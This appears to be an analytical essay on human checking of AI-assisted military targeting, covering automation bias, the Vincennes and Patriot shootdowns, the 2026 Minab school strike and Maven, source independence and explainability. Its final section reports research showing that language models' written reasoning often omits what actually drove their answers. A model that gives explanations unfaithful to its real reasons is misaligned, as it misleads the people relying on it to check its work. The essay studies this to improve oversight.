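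Lyell and Coiera's reasoning implies that reviewers will leave more errors uncorrected when they check whether a man belongs to an armed group than when they check whether a photograph shows a launcher, even with the same time and training. An army could make checking easier by putting the evidence most likely to refute a recommendation on the first screen, so that analysts do not have to search for it.

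The less often a system is wrong, the less likely it is that a contradiction from another source reveals a real error. Suppose an analyst's second source contradicts 90 percent of wrong recommendations, but also 5 percent of good ones, perhaps because a map is old or a translator misheard. Among 1,000 recommendations from a system that is wrong 10 percent of the time, the analyst will find 90 real contradictions and 45 false ones. If the system is wrong 1 percent of the time, the analyst will find nine real contradictions and about 50 false ones. An analyst who has learned from experience that most contradictions are false will tend to explain away the next one, usually correctly.

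The more accurate system is still better. Even unchecked, it would let through 10 bad targets in 1,000, the same number as the less accurate system with a diligent analyst. But the analyst adds much less to it, and a commander can't rely on the review to catch the remaining errors. A sensible rule would be to treat a contradiction as a reason to find a third source, without expecting the analyst to decide on the spot which of the first two is wrong.

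It is less certain that people's vigilance keeps falling as correct recommendations accumulate. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, students who had never seen the software fail followed the wrong diagnosis in six of 22 cases after five correct diagnoses, and in three of 22 cases after 20 correct diagnoses. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the longer run did not appear to make them more careless. They may have trusted the software from the beginning, or two hours may be too short for a decline that takes months in a real job.

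### Training people by letting the machine fail

Students were less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis if they had already seen the software fail. In the second experiment, half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all of them received one at the end. Two of the 44 who had seen the earlier failure followed the final diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had seen only correct ones. Before that final diagnosis, the students who had seen a failure also opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent for the others. Over the session, the first group's stated trust in the software gradually recovered, but they kept checking. All the students had been warned that the software could fail, so seeing it fail evidently had an effect beyond that of the warning.

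Experiencing one kind of software failure in training did not help people catch other kinds. Bahner and colleagues trained some students with software that failed to raise an alarm for two of ten faults, and only told the others that failures might happen. At the first missed alarm in the test, 18 percent of the students who had experienced failures overlooked the fault, compared with 80 percent of the others. But when the software later gave a wrong diagnosis, the two groups were almost equally likely to follow it. In an earlier study by the same laboratory, students who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely when no alarm sounded.

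Training for targeting staff would therefore need to include both false targets that the software proposes and warnings that it fails to give. It would also need examples from each of the system's functions, because an analyst who has seen Maven mislabel a vehicle may still trust its check for outdated records. Exercises are the obvious place to present these failures. Planting false targets in a live queue would keep analysts' experience of errors recent, but someone would have to make certain they were removed before a strike.

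The Berlin sessions lasted hours, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that in real work these effects develop over months or years. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier report of the second experiment, says the share of students who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from 20 to 75 percent in the previous studies. Because results vary so much, an army should measure the benefit on its own staff before relying on it.

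### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force shared with civilian airlines. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board. According to the Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the ship's Aegis system recorded correct readings, but the crew had to work out from them what the aircraft was. The investigation doesn't support the broader claim by Kahn and colleagues that Aegis correctly identified the airliner.

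The mistaken identification came from an operator, who reported a military transponder code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner never sent a military code, and the investigators thought the operator's equipment had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. After the report, members of the crew treated the airliner as an F-14.

Several pieces of evidence available to the crew contradicted this. The airliner was sending a civilian transponder code and climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor. Aegis recorded the climb throughout, but a sailor in the combat centre called out that the plane was descending towards the ship. A petty officer checked an airline timetable but failed to find the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. One officer suggested that the plane might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge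 the remark.

David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, judged that the aircraft was not a threat. By his own later account, he watched it climb and supposed that the Vincennes had information he lacked. He deferred to the better-equipped ship, although his interpretation was better and he could have corrected its crew's.

Fogarty's team attributed the misreading to stress and the unconscious distortion of data, in which people fit what they see to the situation they expect. The sailor who called out a falling altitude resembles the Berlin students who remembered a normal nitrogen flow, except that he was supporting a colleague's diagnosis rather than a machine's. The displays made the misreading more likely. The large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from a small display and compare successive numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. An upward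 arrow might have helped more than another rule about checking. After the investigation, the Navy was advised to make altitude easier to see.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Kahn and colleagues describe the Navy's use of Aegis as biased towards the human and the Army's use of the Patriot air-defence system as biased towards the machine. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, another Patriot missile killed Nathan White, an American Navy pilot, after the system classified his F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

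In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its board of inquiry into the Tornado. Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and its path made it appear to be heading for the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They consulted another source by sending an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but they received no answer. The board thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning its pilots. The battery also had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode.

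People elsewhere in the coalition knew that friendly aircraft were returning to Kuwait and where they were supposed to fly, but the battery had little access to this information. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only by radio through another unit. The crew checked too little information, mostly because too little was available to them. Waiting would have given them new evidence, since the inquiry found that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

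Jovchevski and colleagues cite the Patriot accidents as cases of automation bias, because operators complied with the system's classification after noticing that some of its displays were wrong. Knowing that a system makes mistakes is a reason to doubt it, but it doesn't tell a crew whether the system has misclassified the object now approaching. The crew that fired on the Tornado had some reason to believe the machine, because it had classified the aircraft as a missile and there was no response from the identification system.

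The Patriot crews' training had made this more likely. The British inquiry found that it taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and did not focus on recognising false alarms. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, similarly criticised the system's largely automatic operation, which the Army had designed for heavy missile attacks. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights and so few missiles, even a low rate of misclassification could mean that many of the missiles shown on a crew's screen were friendly aircraft.

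The Defense Science Board also found that the electronic identification system performed poorly, as it had in earlier exercises, and that air-defence units did not share information reliably. Other parts of the force had the flight plan for White's F/A-18 and could follow the aircraft, but that information did not reach the people controlling the missiles in a form that overrode the false track. Even if they had trusted Patriot less, they would have needed a working link to someone who knew what was in the air.

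## Whether the second source is really independent

A second source can correct a targeting recommendation only if it is sometimes right when the first is wrong. A working link to headquarters would not have helped a Patriot crew if staff there had been looking at the same false track. Whether two sources are independent depends on where their information came from, and an operator often can't see that from two matching entries on a screen.

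### How much confidence agreement adds

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, and 900 of them are right. An analyst compares each one with a second source, which confirms 95 percent of the true targets, or 855. If the source's weaknesses are separate from the system's, it might also confirm 10 of the 100 false targets. Of the 865 confirmed recommendations, 855 would be right, so agreement would raise confidence from 90 percent to about 98.8 percent.

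A second source that draws on the same record as the system will usually repeat the system's errors. Suppose 900 of 1,000 recommendations are right, and the source confirms 95 percent of both the right and the wrong ones. The analyst then has 950 confirmed recommendations, of which 855, or 90 percent, are right, the same share as before the check.

| False targets the second source confirms | Recommendations confirmed | Confirmed ones that are right | Unconfirmed ones that are right |
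|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 98.8% | 33% |
| 50% | 905 | 94.5% | 47% |
| 95% | 950 | 90.0% | 90% |

Disagreement is also more useful when the source is independent. If the source confirms only 10 percent of false targets, two-thirds of the recommendations it fails to confirm are wrong, and an analyst should examine all of them closely. If the source relies on the same record as the system, rejecting the recommendations it fails to confirm would lose nine true targets for every false one.

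Written as odds, the same result starts at 9 to 1 that a recommendation is right before the check. Agreement from a second source multiplies those odds by the ratio of how often it confirms true targets to how often it confirms false ones. For the independent source, that ratio is 95 to 10, or 9.5, which raises the odds to 85.5 to 1. For the source with the shared record, it is 95 to 95, so the odds stay at 9 to 1. A third source with separate errors and the same rates as the independent one would multiply the odds by 9.5 again and raise confidence to about 99.9 percent, but a third source that copied the second would add nothing.

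A second source can provide an independent check for one kind of mistake but not another. A new photograph can show that a base has become a school, but a plywood rocket launcher may look as real in the new photograph as in the old one. An intercepted call might reveal that the launcher is fake without mentioning the school.

### How sources come to share an error

Sources often share an error because they use a common database. The Defense Intelligence Agency maintains the American database of potential targets. Each entry has a unique "basic encyclopedia" number, and various commands and agencies share responsibility for updating the entries, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* The numbers help staff in different offices confirm that they are discussing the same place, but if an entry's category is wrong, all of those offices receive the same error. Maven combines many sources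 of data, but if only one of them records what a building is used for, an analyst checking the building's use has only one source.

Copied reports are hard to spot. Suppose an informant tells one agency that a house is a weapons store. A second agency quotes the first agency's report, a third quotes the second, and an analyst who searches for the address finds three documents from three agencies. All of them depend on one person, who may have lied or had information that was years out of date. The copies may also omit the date of the conversation and any doubts the informant expressed. To discover that the documents share a source, the analyst has to trace each one back to the person or sensor that supplied the information, which is difficult if the software doesn't show where its findings came from.

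Photographs of the same age can mislead even when analysts interpret them correctly. Two satellites might photograph a site in the same month, and two analysts working separately might agree on what the pictures show, but the site may have changed since then.

An analyst who has already seen the model's recommendation may not be an independent source, even when looking at new evidence. Similarly, a model trained on analysts' past decisions will tend to repeat their mistakes, so its agreement with them is weak evidence that they were right.

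Missing information can create the same false agreement. A site's absence from the no-strike list supports an attack only if somebody would have listed the site had it been protected.

### What happened at Minab

Around 10:45 a.m. on Saturday, 28 February 2026, the first day of Iran's working week, at least six strikes hit an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval compound in Minab. A seventh appears to have hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school beside the compound's northwest corner. Bloomberg later reported that two Tomahawks hit the school and its grounds. The number of weapons remains unsettled, according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press reconstruction carried by 95.5 WSB.

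The school building had once been part of the compound, and the target database still listed it that way. Public evidence had contradicted the entry for years. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's report, describes a commercial satellite image from 2018 that already showed a football pitch, rows for school assembly and playground markings. The American analyst's 2019 warning never reached the database.

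In late February, an order for an extensive assault left staff much less time to finalise targets than in earlier wars. With Maven, they did in minutes work that had once taken hours. The platform they used to develop targets had built-in alerts for old data, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays a CNN report of 7 July. Common Dreams, citing the same report, writes that senior officers received messages that the intelligence behind the target list "needed to be re-vetted". Two of CNN's three sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for the sake of "expediency".

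An alert of this kind indicates only how old the existing information about a building is, so it is not independent information about the building. The law professor Adil Haque noted that the intelligence on many of the Iranian targets was more than ten years old, so many targets besides the school may have had the same alert. But the alert gave commanders a good reason to order a new photograph, which would have been independent information.

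Some Central Command staff expected Maven to detect stale or contradictory intelligence by itself, according to *Провал разведки и технологий* ("A failure of intelligence and technology"; Kalinin, 2026), the Ukrainian outlet Focus's summary of Bloomberg's report. If so, they treated the absence of a flag as a second source confirming the target. But Palantir did not add a function for re-examining the intelligence behind a target until after the strike. If Maven could not detect this kind of error in February, it would have raised no flag whether the building was a barracks or a school, like the source in the earlier example that confirmed every target, true or false.

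Staff cuts removed another group of people who might have checked the Minab site. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon cut its civilian harm units by about 90 percent, and Bloomberg's sources said that nobody from those units reviewed the site. Zhang (2026) had already reported in July, in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, that Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. Current and former staff of the civilian harm programme told ProPublica that it is impossible to know whether a stronger team would have prevented civilian deaths in Iran. Such a team might also have missed the school if it had started from the same database entry.

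### What is official, what is anonymous and what is disputed

The United States has said very little on the record. According to The Yeshiva World, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, but the military had not officially accepted responsibility by late September. On 19 May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quoted Cooper as saying the investigation was "coming to an end", but the Pentagon has still not published it.

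President Trump has disputed American responsibility. In March he claimed that Iran also had Tomahawks, but munitions experts interviewed for *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) rejected that claim. In late June he said, "I don't think it was us", though in July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. The evidence against his denial is strong. *Pentagon elevates investigation into Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes a video of what experts believe is a Tomahawk hitting near the school. Reuters confirmed the location by matching buildings, trees and roads with satellite images. The military's preliminary assessment also found the United States at fault, according to an official quoted in OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).

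Nearly everything known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. Most outlets that published the story repeated one of a few investigations. The New Arab and Common Dreams relied on CNN, while Kalinin and Erfan relied on Bloomberg, so these four articles amount to two sources at most. Even CNN, Bloomberg and The New York Times may have spoken to some of the same people. But the outdated record is well established, because all three reported it and anyone can compare the old and new satellite images. The claim that warnings were bypassed comes from CNN's three sources, and the claim that staff expected Maven to catch the problem comes from people Bloomberg interviewed. Outsiders have no comparable evidence for testing the claim about Maven.

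The death toll also varies with the source.

| Who gave the figure | Reported deaths |
|---|---|
| Bloomberg, September 2026 | More than 150, including at least 123 children |
| UN mission | 157 |
| NPR, March 2026, as carried by OPB | At least 165 |
| Iranian authorities, to The New York Times | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media | 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults |

Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed lists containing dozens of names and matched some of them to the names on body bags and caskets. The matches confirm some of the deaths but don't establish the total, and the Associated Press had found no complete list by July. The minimum figures are compatible with the higher ones, so the sources disagree less than they seem to. Erfan reports that the UN considers the strike likely to meet the legal definition of a war crime.

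Accounts of Maven's role differ more sharply. According to the Arms Control Association, officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called "human error in wartime". Albergotti, whose sources also blamed people, calls it a mistake that AI would be unlikely to make. By September, Bloomberg's sources listed excessive reliance on Maven among the causes. In Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blames AI for the strike, but the article describes AI as one of three failures, along with old intelligence and the staff cuts.

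These accounts conflict less once it is clear which role each one describes. Maven did not create the error, because the entry was out of date before the Pentagon founded the project in 2017, but it probably passed the error on. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* reports 13,500 American strikes in Iran, almost all of them supported by Maven, so it would be surprising if the strike on the school were an exception. Whether Maven also gave staff false reassurance depends on what they believed it would catch. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If some staff were counting on the software to identify those deficiencies, they were relying on a check that Palantir says it was not responsible for providing.

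Defense One (2026) argues that the strike shows Maven moving targeting faster than people can validate each step. That fits the reports about the last days of February, but haste can't explain why reviewers also missed the school in the years before the war, when they had plenty of time. A slower campaign would have helped only if someone had used the extra time to check a source other than the entry.

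The inquiries into the strike have also had problems with independence. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reported in July that the military had completed the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week. It had not ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that an investigation led by an outside general was meant to replace that stage, because it had no ties to the agencies involved in the strike. This is partly reasonable, since the DIA would have been examining an error in its own database. But its analysts could have given the general evidence without deciding who was at fault.

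The general's findings reached Central Command in April. According to Cohen's sources, the command then let only a few officers see the interview material, although commanders still ordering strikes in Iran could have learned from it. The official said the delay was due to failures that went back years and needed more study.

### Which source would have revealed the school

Several sources could have revealed the school, at different steps of the American process.

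| Step | Independent source | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining the database entry | New satellite images; the analyst's 2019 note | Staff reviewed the building several times and left the entry unchanged |
| Building the target file | The school's website; Iranian business listings | Commanders bypassed warnings about old data |
| Vetting by other agencies | Their own images, intercepts and informants | Unclear whether anyone vetted the target |
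| Estimating civilian harm | A current image or map of the surroundings | Nobody from the civilian harm units reviewed the site |
| Human review 24 to 48 hours before | A current satellite image | Disputed; Global Security Review maintains that people validated the target with satellite imagery |
| Missile in flight | None, since it flies to stored coordinates | The missile hit the school |

A current satellite image at the final human review was the last realistic chance to catch the error, but only if the reviewer had interpreted it correctly. Albergotti's sources describe the changes in the imagery as subtle, whereas Erfan considers the 2018 picture unmistakable. Both could be right. A football pitch is obvious to someone asking what a building is for, but someone checking that a known base is still standing may not think about it, particularly since soldiers play football too.

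The school's website would have needed much less interpretation. Brian Hudson, who wrote the commentary on the missing stop rule, notes that the school had a public website with photographs of its pupils. An analyst who matched it to the building would have had a plain statement that it was a school, from people with no connection to the DIA's records. An enemy could put up a false website to protect a base, so a website alone doesn't prove that a building is civilian. It would be much harder to fake the website and also fill a yard with children for months of satellite photographs. The two sources can go wrong in different ways, so together they would have been strong evidence that the building was a school.

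The best time to do this search was when staff were building or updating the target file. The United States had compiled its Iranian target lists over decades, so the analyst could have spent a whole afternoon on the search. By the final review, more than a thousand other targets also needed attention, which left less time for it.

The 2019 note was the most frustrating miss, because the military already had the correct information and only needed to connect it to the database entry. The New Arab mentions that a separate surveillance tool picked up the changes, though this may be the same episode or a second one. In either case, the information was kept apart from the database, which made it independent but also kept it from anyone who could use it. An army has to collect information from its sources separately and then combine it before the decision.

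### What Central Command changed

Since the strike, Central Command has turned to AI to verify intelligence as well as to find targets. The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting describes several changes, which add varying amounts of independent information.

Palantir says Maven's new function for re-examining intelligence can find inaccuracies "that human review missed". The function mainly compares records the military already has. It could have identified the school if Maven had been able to read the 2019 note beside the entry, but it can't find a fact that is missing from every record it searches.

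The additional open-source material is more valuable because shop listings, school websites and local maps come from people who have never seen the target database. It is meant to help analysts decide whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command has also tightened the procedure for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike. This should reduce the problem of old photographs if refreshing a target means getting a new image. But a reviewer could also refresh a target by confirming that the database entry has not changed, and a reviewer who did that would have approved the school again.

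Pentagon officials emphasise that commanders, not Maven, decide which targets to select or remove. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old or wrong intelligence will lead to another deadly mistake. The bypassed warnings are a good reason to take that worry seriously, since a better alert won't prevent a mistake if a commander in a hurry can dismiss it as easily as the last one.

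### When one machine can check another

The basic case for having software check software is sound. Suppose an analyst needs 20 minutes to search for civilian uses of a building and study a new image. Doing this for 1,000 targets would take 333 hours. In the invented example, the independent source fails to confirm 135 recommendations, of which 90 are wrong. If software acted as that source, analysts could examine those 135 in 45 hours, including 90 of the 100 errors. Examining 135 targets at random would take just as long but turn up only about 14 errors. The other 865 recommendations would still include ten false targets, so they would not be safe to strike without an analyst's review.

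Software can compare an old image with a new one without any information about what the database lists. This is hard to arrange for an analyst who has worked on the file for a year and already knows the listing.

For the check to count as independent, the second system has to use evidence the first did not use and have no access to the first one's conclusion. Choosing software from a different company does not ensure this. Two models from rival companies will probably classify a building the same way if both use the DIA's category for it, and two image models may do so if their makers trained them on the same labelled pictures. A language model given the target file and asked whether the file is correct may do little more than restate it. Two systems from one company could still be fairly independent if the first used the military's files and the second used only this week's satellite image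 and local websites.

Separate inputs make separate errors likely but don't guarantee them, so an army should measure how often the second system confirms false targets. Staff could give it 200 targets that they know to be false, 150 based on misread photographs and 50 on outdated records. Suppose it confirms five of the first group and 25 of the second. Its overall rate of 15 percent would hide the fact that it confirms half of the false targets based on outdated records. For a building like the school at Minab, where the concern is an outdated record, the system's agreement would multiply the odds that the target was real by only 1.9, even if it confirmed 95 percent of true targets.

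This kind of test requires a good collection of past mistakes. The Intercept (2026) reported in July that the Pentagon had scrapped a database of civilian harm records while developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments, and that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had shrunk from 40 staff to nine. Records of strikes that killed the wrong people are among the few places an army could find false targets that had passed its checks. The people who used to compile them would also have been well suited to investigate the cases the new software flags.

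## Whether operators need explanations or proof of reliability

A new photograph showing that the recommended target is a school can refute the recommendation even if nobody knows how the software arrived at it. Operators often have no such photograph and must rely on the system's explanation of the recommendation or on its record with earlier ones. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers disagree about how much the explanation matters.

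### The dispute over explainability

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that commanders cannot properly judge a recommendation without knowing why the system made it. To decide whether the target is military and weigh the advantage of striking it against the harm to civilians, Sullivan says, they need to know what information led to the recommendation and how the system weighed it. Neural networks make that hard because they combine millions or billions of numbers in ways that would mean nothing to a person even if an engineer could trace them.

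Sullivan says weighing military advantage is especially hard to leave to software because the advantage changes with the campaign. For example, a system might rank a bridge highly because of a plan the commander dropped yesterday, and a commander who sees only the ranking would not know about the mismatch. Sullivan also complains that governments have lost interest in the problem. NATO made explainability a core principle of its first AI strategy but set no goals for it in the revised version.

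In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), Nathan Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks explanations are valuable mainly to the engineers who train a system or investigate its failures, while the people who use it in combat need to predict what it will do, which they learn by training with it. Wood compares them to the handler of an army dog, who can't read the dog's mind but knows when it is about to misbehave. He can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in a pet dog, Buddy, but doubts that a written guide would help a stranger do the same. A stranger told that Buddy sniffs faster when he knows there is food nearby wouldn't know how fast Buddy normally sniffs.

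Wood also fears that armies will treat explainability as a "check box" and give a system to people who have hardly trained with it. One of Wood's examples is the Vincennes, where the crew's poor teamwork caused the disaster and an explanation of how Aegis worked would not have prevented it.

The comparison with a dog handler works less well for targeting software. A handler soon sees whether the dog was right, but an analyst may never learn who was in the building. An analyst can therefore grow comfortable with a system over years of use without discovering its mistakes. Wood also writes mostly about weapons that choose their own targets, where nobody reads explanations during a mission. And Wood assumes that armies will set their systems to avoid false targets even if that means missing some real ones, whereas B. said that the Israeli army lowered Lavender's threshold when it ran short of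 targets.

Sullivan's argument is more convincing about the information behind a recommendation than about how the system weighed it. A reviewer at Minab needed to know that the database entry was old, and understanding the model's mathematics would not have helped. A system can list its sources and their dates even if nobody can explain its neural network.

Kovite (2019) points out in *I, Black Box* that people do not explain their own decisions very well either. In one experiment she describes, students who had memorised the words "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. They explained their choice by saying that they liked the box or that their mothers used it. Her military example is the 2015 American attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed about 40 civilians. A member of the aircrew asked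 whether the people outside the building might be civilians. The man on the ground answered that the people there were hostile because the Taliban controlled the compound. His reason assumed an answer to the question the crew had asked.

Military practitioners seem to want both explanations and experience with a system. In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, a 2023 survey report, one practitioner said that understanding a system's "logic tree" would lead to trust. Another asked for a confidence level on each piece of data, and enough time and training to get to know the system. According to *Trusted Partners*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, defence researchers have put more effort into building features such as explainability into systems than into studying trust between people and machines.

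### What each form of explanation can expose

A targeting screen can present reasons in several forms, and each helps with different mistakes. The examples below are invented.

| Form of explanation | An error it could expose | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| List of source reports | The label "naval facility" comes from a record that is 12 years old | Sources the system never had |
| Highlighted part of an image | The software called a truck a launcher because of a shadow beside it | Whether the picture is still current |
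| Feature weights, which give the influence of each item of data on a score | A man's score depends almost entirely on calls to one number, which is his brother's | Whether frequent calls are good evidence of membership |
| Confidence score | The software is unsure about a vehicle half hidden by trees | Mistakes the software makes confidently |
| Summary written by a language model | The report it cites does not support its claim | Reports it left out; what actually produced the recommendation |

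Highlighted images can look more informative than they are. Wood recounts an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which software highlighted the parts of a dog photograph that counted as evidence for a Siberian husky, then the parts that counted as evidence for a transverse flute. The two sets of highlights were very similar. A reviewer who saw only the husky highlights would probably have found them reassuring.

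Feature weights have a similar weakness. Suppose an electrician scores 85 out of 100, mainly because he often visits a building that militants use. The weights show the analyst that the visits raised his score, but the analyst still has to find out that he goes there to do electrical work.

A confidence score usually covers only one of the claims in a recommendation. Software might correctly match a building in a photograph to a database entry with 99 percent confidence, even though the entry is wrong about what the building is for.

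### Explanations that make the answer easier to verify

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. They illustrate this with a maze. If software reports only that a route to the exit exists, a person has to solve the maze to check. If it also draws the route, the person can follow the line and quickly see whether it crosses a wall.

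Unlike the drawn route, most explanations describe how the software reached its answer. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects but concludes that the film was terrible. Software wrongly classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The explanation is plausible because the highlighted words are positive, but the answer is still wrong. Software can also be right for a bad reason, and an analyst who sees that it relied on a shadow might then reject a real launcher.

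Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, the person and the software together did better than either alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three it was also true when the person saw only a recommendation and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, although five is a small number and Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification.

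Even inaccurate software can be useful if its answers are easy to check. In Fok and Weld's example, the software is right only 10 percent of the time, but its users can always tell when it is right. Someone who is 80 percent accurate alone would reach 82 percent by accepting the software's correct answers and working out the rest, and someone who is 50 percent accurate alone would reach 55 percent.

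The maze also shows that a check can work in only one direction, since a valid route proves that the maze has a solution but an invalid one does not prove that it has none. Similarly, a photograph of children in a playground can establish that a building is a school, but a photograph of an empty yard cannot establish that it is a barracks. So an explanation that supports a military label will often be harder to verify than one that refutes it.

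Ranking targets is harder still. If software said which of three exits was closest, a person checking its answer would need to see the routes to all three, not just one. Similarly, an explanation of why a radar station is important doesn't help a commander decide whether it is more important than the missile battery below it on the list.

### Why more approvals are not evidence of better judgement

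Most of the experiments that Fok and Weld reviewed used older, simpler systems. Newer software writes fluent explanations, but a recent experiment suggests that these don't make its mistakes much easier to find. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Three car experts had already determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right exactly 75 percent of the time.

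Some participants saw only the software's overall advice. Others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details, each with a written explanation. The figures below restate the published percentages as counts per 1,000 pieces of advice.

| Per 1,000 pieces of advice | Overall advice only | With separate assessments and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 508 | 580 |
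| Accepted wrong advice | 141 | 161 |
| Rejected right advice | 242 | 170 |
| Rejected wrong advice | 109 | 89 |
| Share of accepted advice that was right | 78% | 78% |

With the fuller display, people accepted 741 pieces of advice instead of 649, but the advice they accepted was no more likely to be right. Their overall accuracy still rose from 62 to 67 percent because the software was better at the task than they were, and accepting all of its advice would have scored 75 percent.

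With a worse system, the same change in behaviour would have done harm. If the advice had been right only 40 percent of the time and people had still accepted right and wrong advice at the rates they did, the fuller display would have lowered their accuracy slightly, from about 53 to 52 percent. Overall accuracy also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. Turning down a fairly priced car is about as bad as overpaying for one, but in targeting, the 20 extra pieces of wrong advice that people accepted could be 20 extra strikes on the wrong people.

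The written explanations did less harm than the separate assessments. Explanations alone made people more willing to accept correct advice and had no statistically detectable effect on how often they rejected wrong advice. The separate assessments reduced the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 42 to 36 percent.

This drop came from the cases in which the two assessments agreed. When people could see the agreement, they rejected only 25 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5 percent when they could not. They had taken the agreement as confirmation, even though both assessments came from the same model and the researchers had made the advice equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. When the assessments disagreed, seeing the conflict made almost no difference.

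In a real targeting system, agreement between an image and an intercepted call may well be informative. The participants were also ordinary car buyers who never found out whether they had been right, though many analysts never find out either. An army that adds such a display to its targeting software should still expect more approvals, and should not take them as proof that its analysts' judgment has improved.

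To show that an explanation improves judgement, an army would have to plant known errors and compare how many of those errors people reject with and without the explanation. The Israeli experiment could not show whether added detail made anyone more accurate.

### When people read the explanation instead of the evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people a task that resembles target review more closely. A language model classified claims as true or false, and participants chose whether to use its verdict or ask for more research. They had five minutes for each claim and could open two source documents with a click. Some also saw a written explanation that gave reasons either for the verdict or for the model's uncertainty.

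Among participants who had no written explanation, 83 percent opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those who had one. Those with an explanation were not noticeably worse at spotting errors. Participants accepted 36 percent of the wrong verdicts when they had no explanation, 39 percent when the explanation defended the verdict and 32 percent when it described the uncertainty, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

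The explanations drew on the two documents, so people who read less of those documents may have missed little. An analyst who reads only a summary of 40 reports is at greater risk of missing something important, because the summary might omit the only report that the building is a school. The people who trusted the system most also used the documents least, so the people who most need to check its recommendations may be the least likely to do so.

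Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies only 10 to 28 percent of people followed links to a system's sources. In their own experiment, where the documents were available on the same screen, all but three of the 208 participants opened at least some of them. A simple improvement to targeting software would be to show the original image or intercept beside the recommendation, instead of a reference number that the analyst has to look up.

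### Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

A written explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the model's answer. Researchers commonly test this by planting a hint in a question, such as a remark that the user favours a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the explanation mentions it.

Models' explanations often leave out what influenced their answers. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites tests by Young on 12 models with public weights. The stated reasoning was faithful in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of cases, depending on the model, and training affected faithfulness more than model size did. The paper also cites a finding that a common training method, which rewards models only for correct answers, reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without reducing accuracy.

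These percentages are rough. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that the result varies with the software used to classify the models' reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) adds that the reasoning a model writes before answering can diverge from its answer to the user. None of these figures comes from a targeting system, and the models inside Maven may do better or worse.

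Suppose a commander writes that a site is probably a headquarters and asks a language model to assess it. The model rates the site a probable headquarters, largely because of the commander's remark, but its summary cites only heavy radio traffic. The analyst who reads the summary will think the assessment is based on the radio traffic, and the commander will think the model has independently confirmed the suspicion.

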